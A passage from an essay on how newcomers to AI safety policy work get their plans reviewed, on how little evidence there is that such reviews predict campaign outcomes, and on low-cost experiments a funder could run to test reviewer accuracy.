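Newcomers have trouble getting a review because they don't know whom to ask, and busy experts may not answer a stranger. 80,000 Hours suggests that people who can't build a network of people to consult may do better to stick to safer work. This advice protects the field from beginners' mistakes, but it also lets established people quietly keep out anyone who disagrees with them. Orpheus found the AI safety community in Washington "overly protectionistic" towards new efforts, and would have preferred newcomers to get practical tips and specific warnings. Funders could help by paying a few experienced people to review strangers'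 plans within a week, as long as the reviewers didn't also decide who gets funding.

Little evidence shows that such reviews lead to better outcomes, and this is their most serious weakness. The arithmetic is sound if reviewers are independent and right 84% of the time, but nobody has measured how often people correctly predict the effects of a political campaign. If they do no better than chance, a rule that two objections from five reviewers stop a plan would block 81% of plans, whether good or harmful. The historical cases don't help much, since nobody can observe what would have happened in the 1970s without the pause, or if Orpheus had gone to Washington without the advice.

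A funder could find out more at modest cost. For every campaign it considers, it could ask reviewers to estimate the chance of specific results, such as a sponsor withdrawing from a bill, and later compare the estimates with what happened in the campaigns it funded. It could also choose at random which of its moderately risky projects receive a full review, then see whether those projects do better. The experiment would have to leave out the most dangerous plans, because no responsible funder would let those go ahead without a review.
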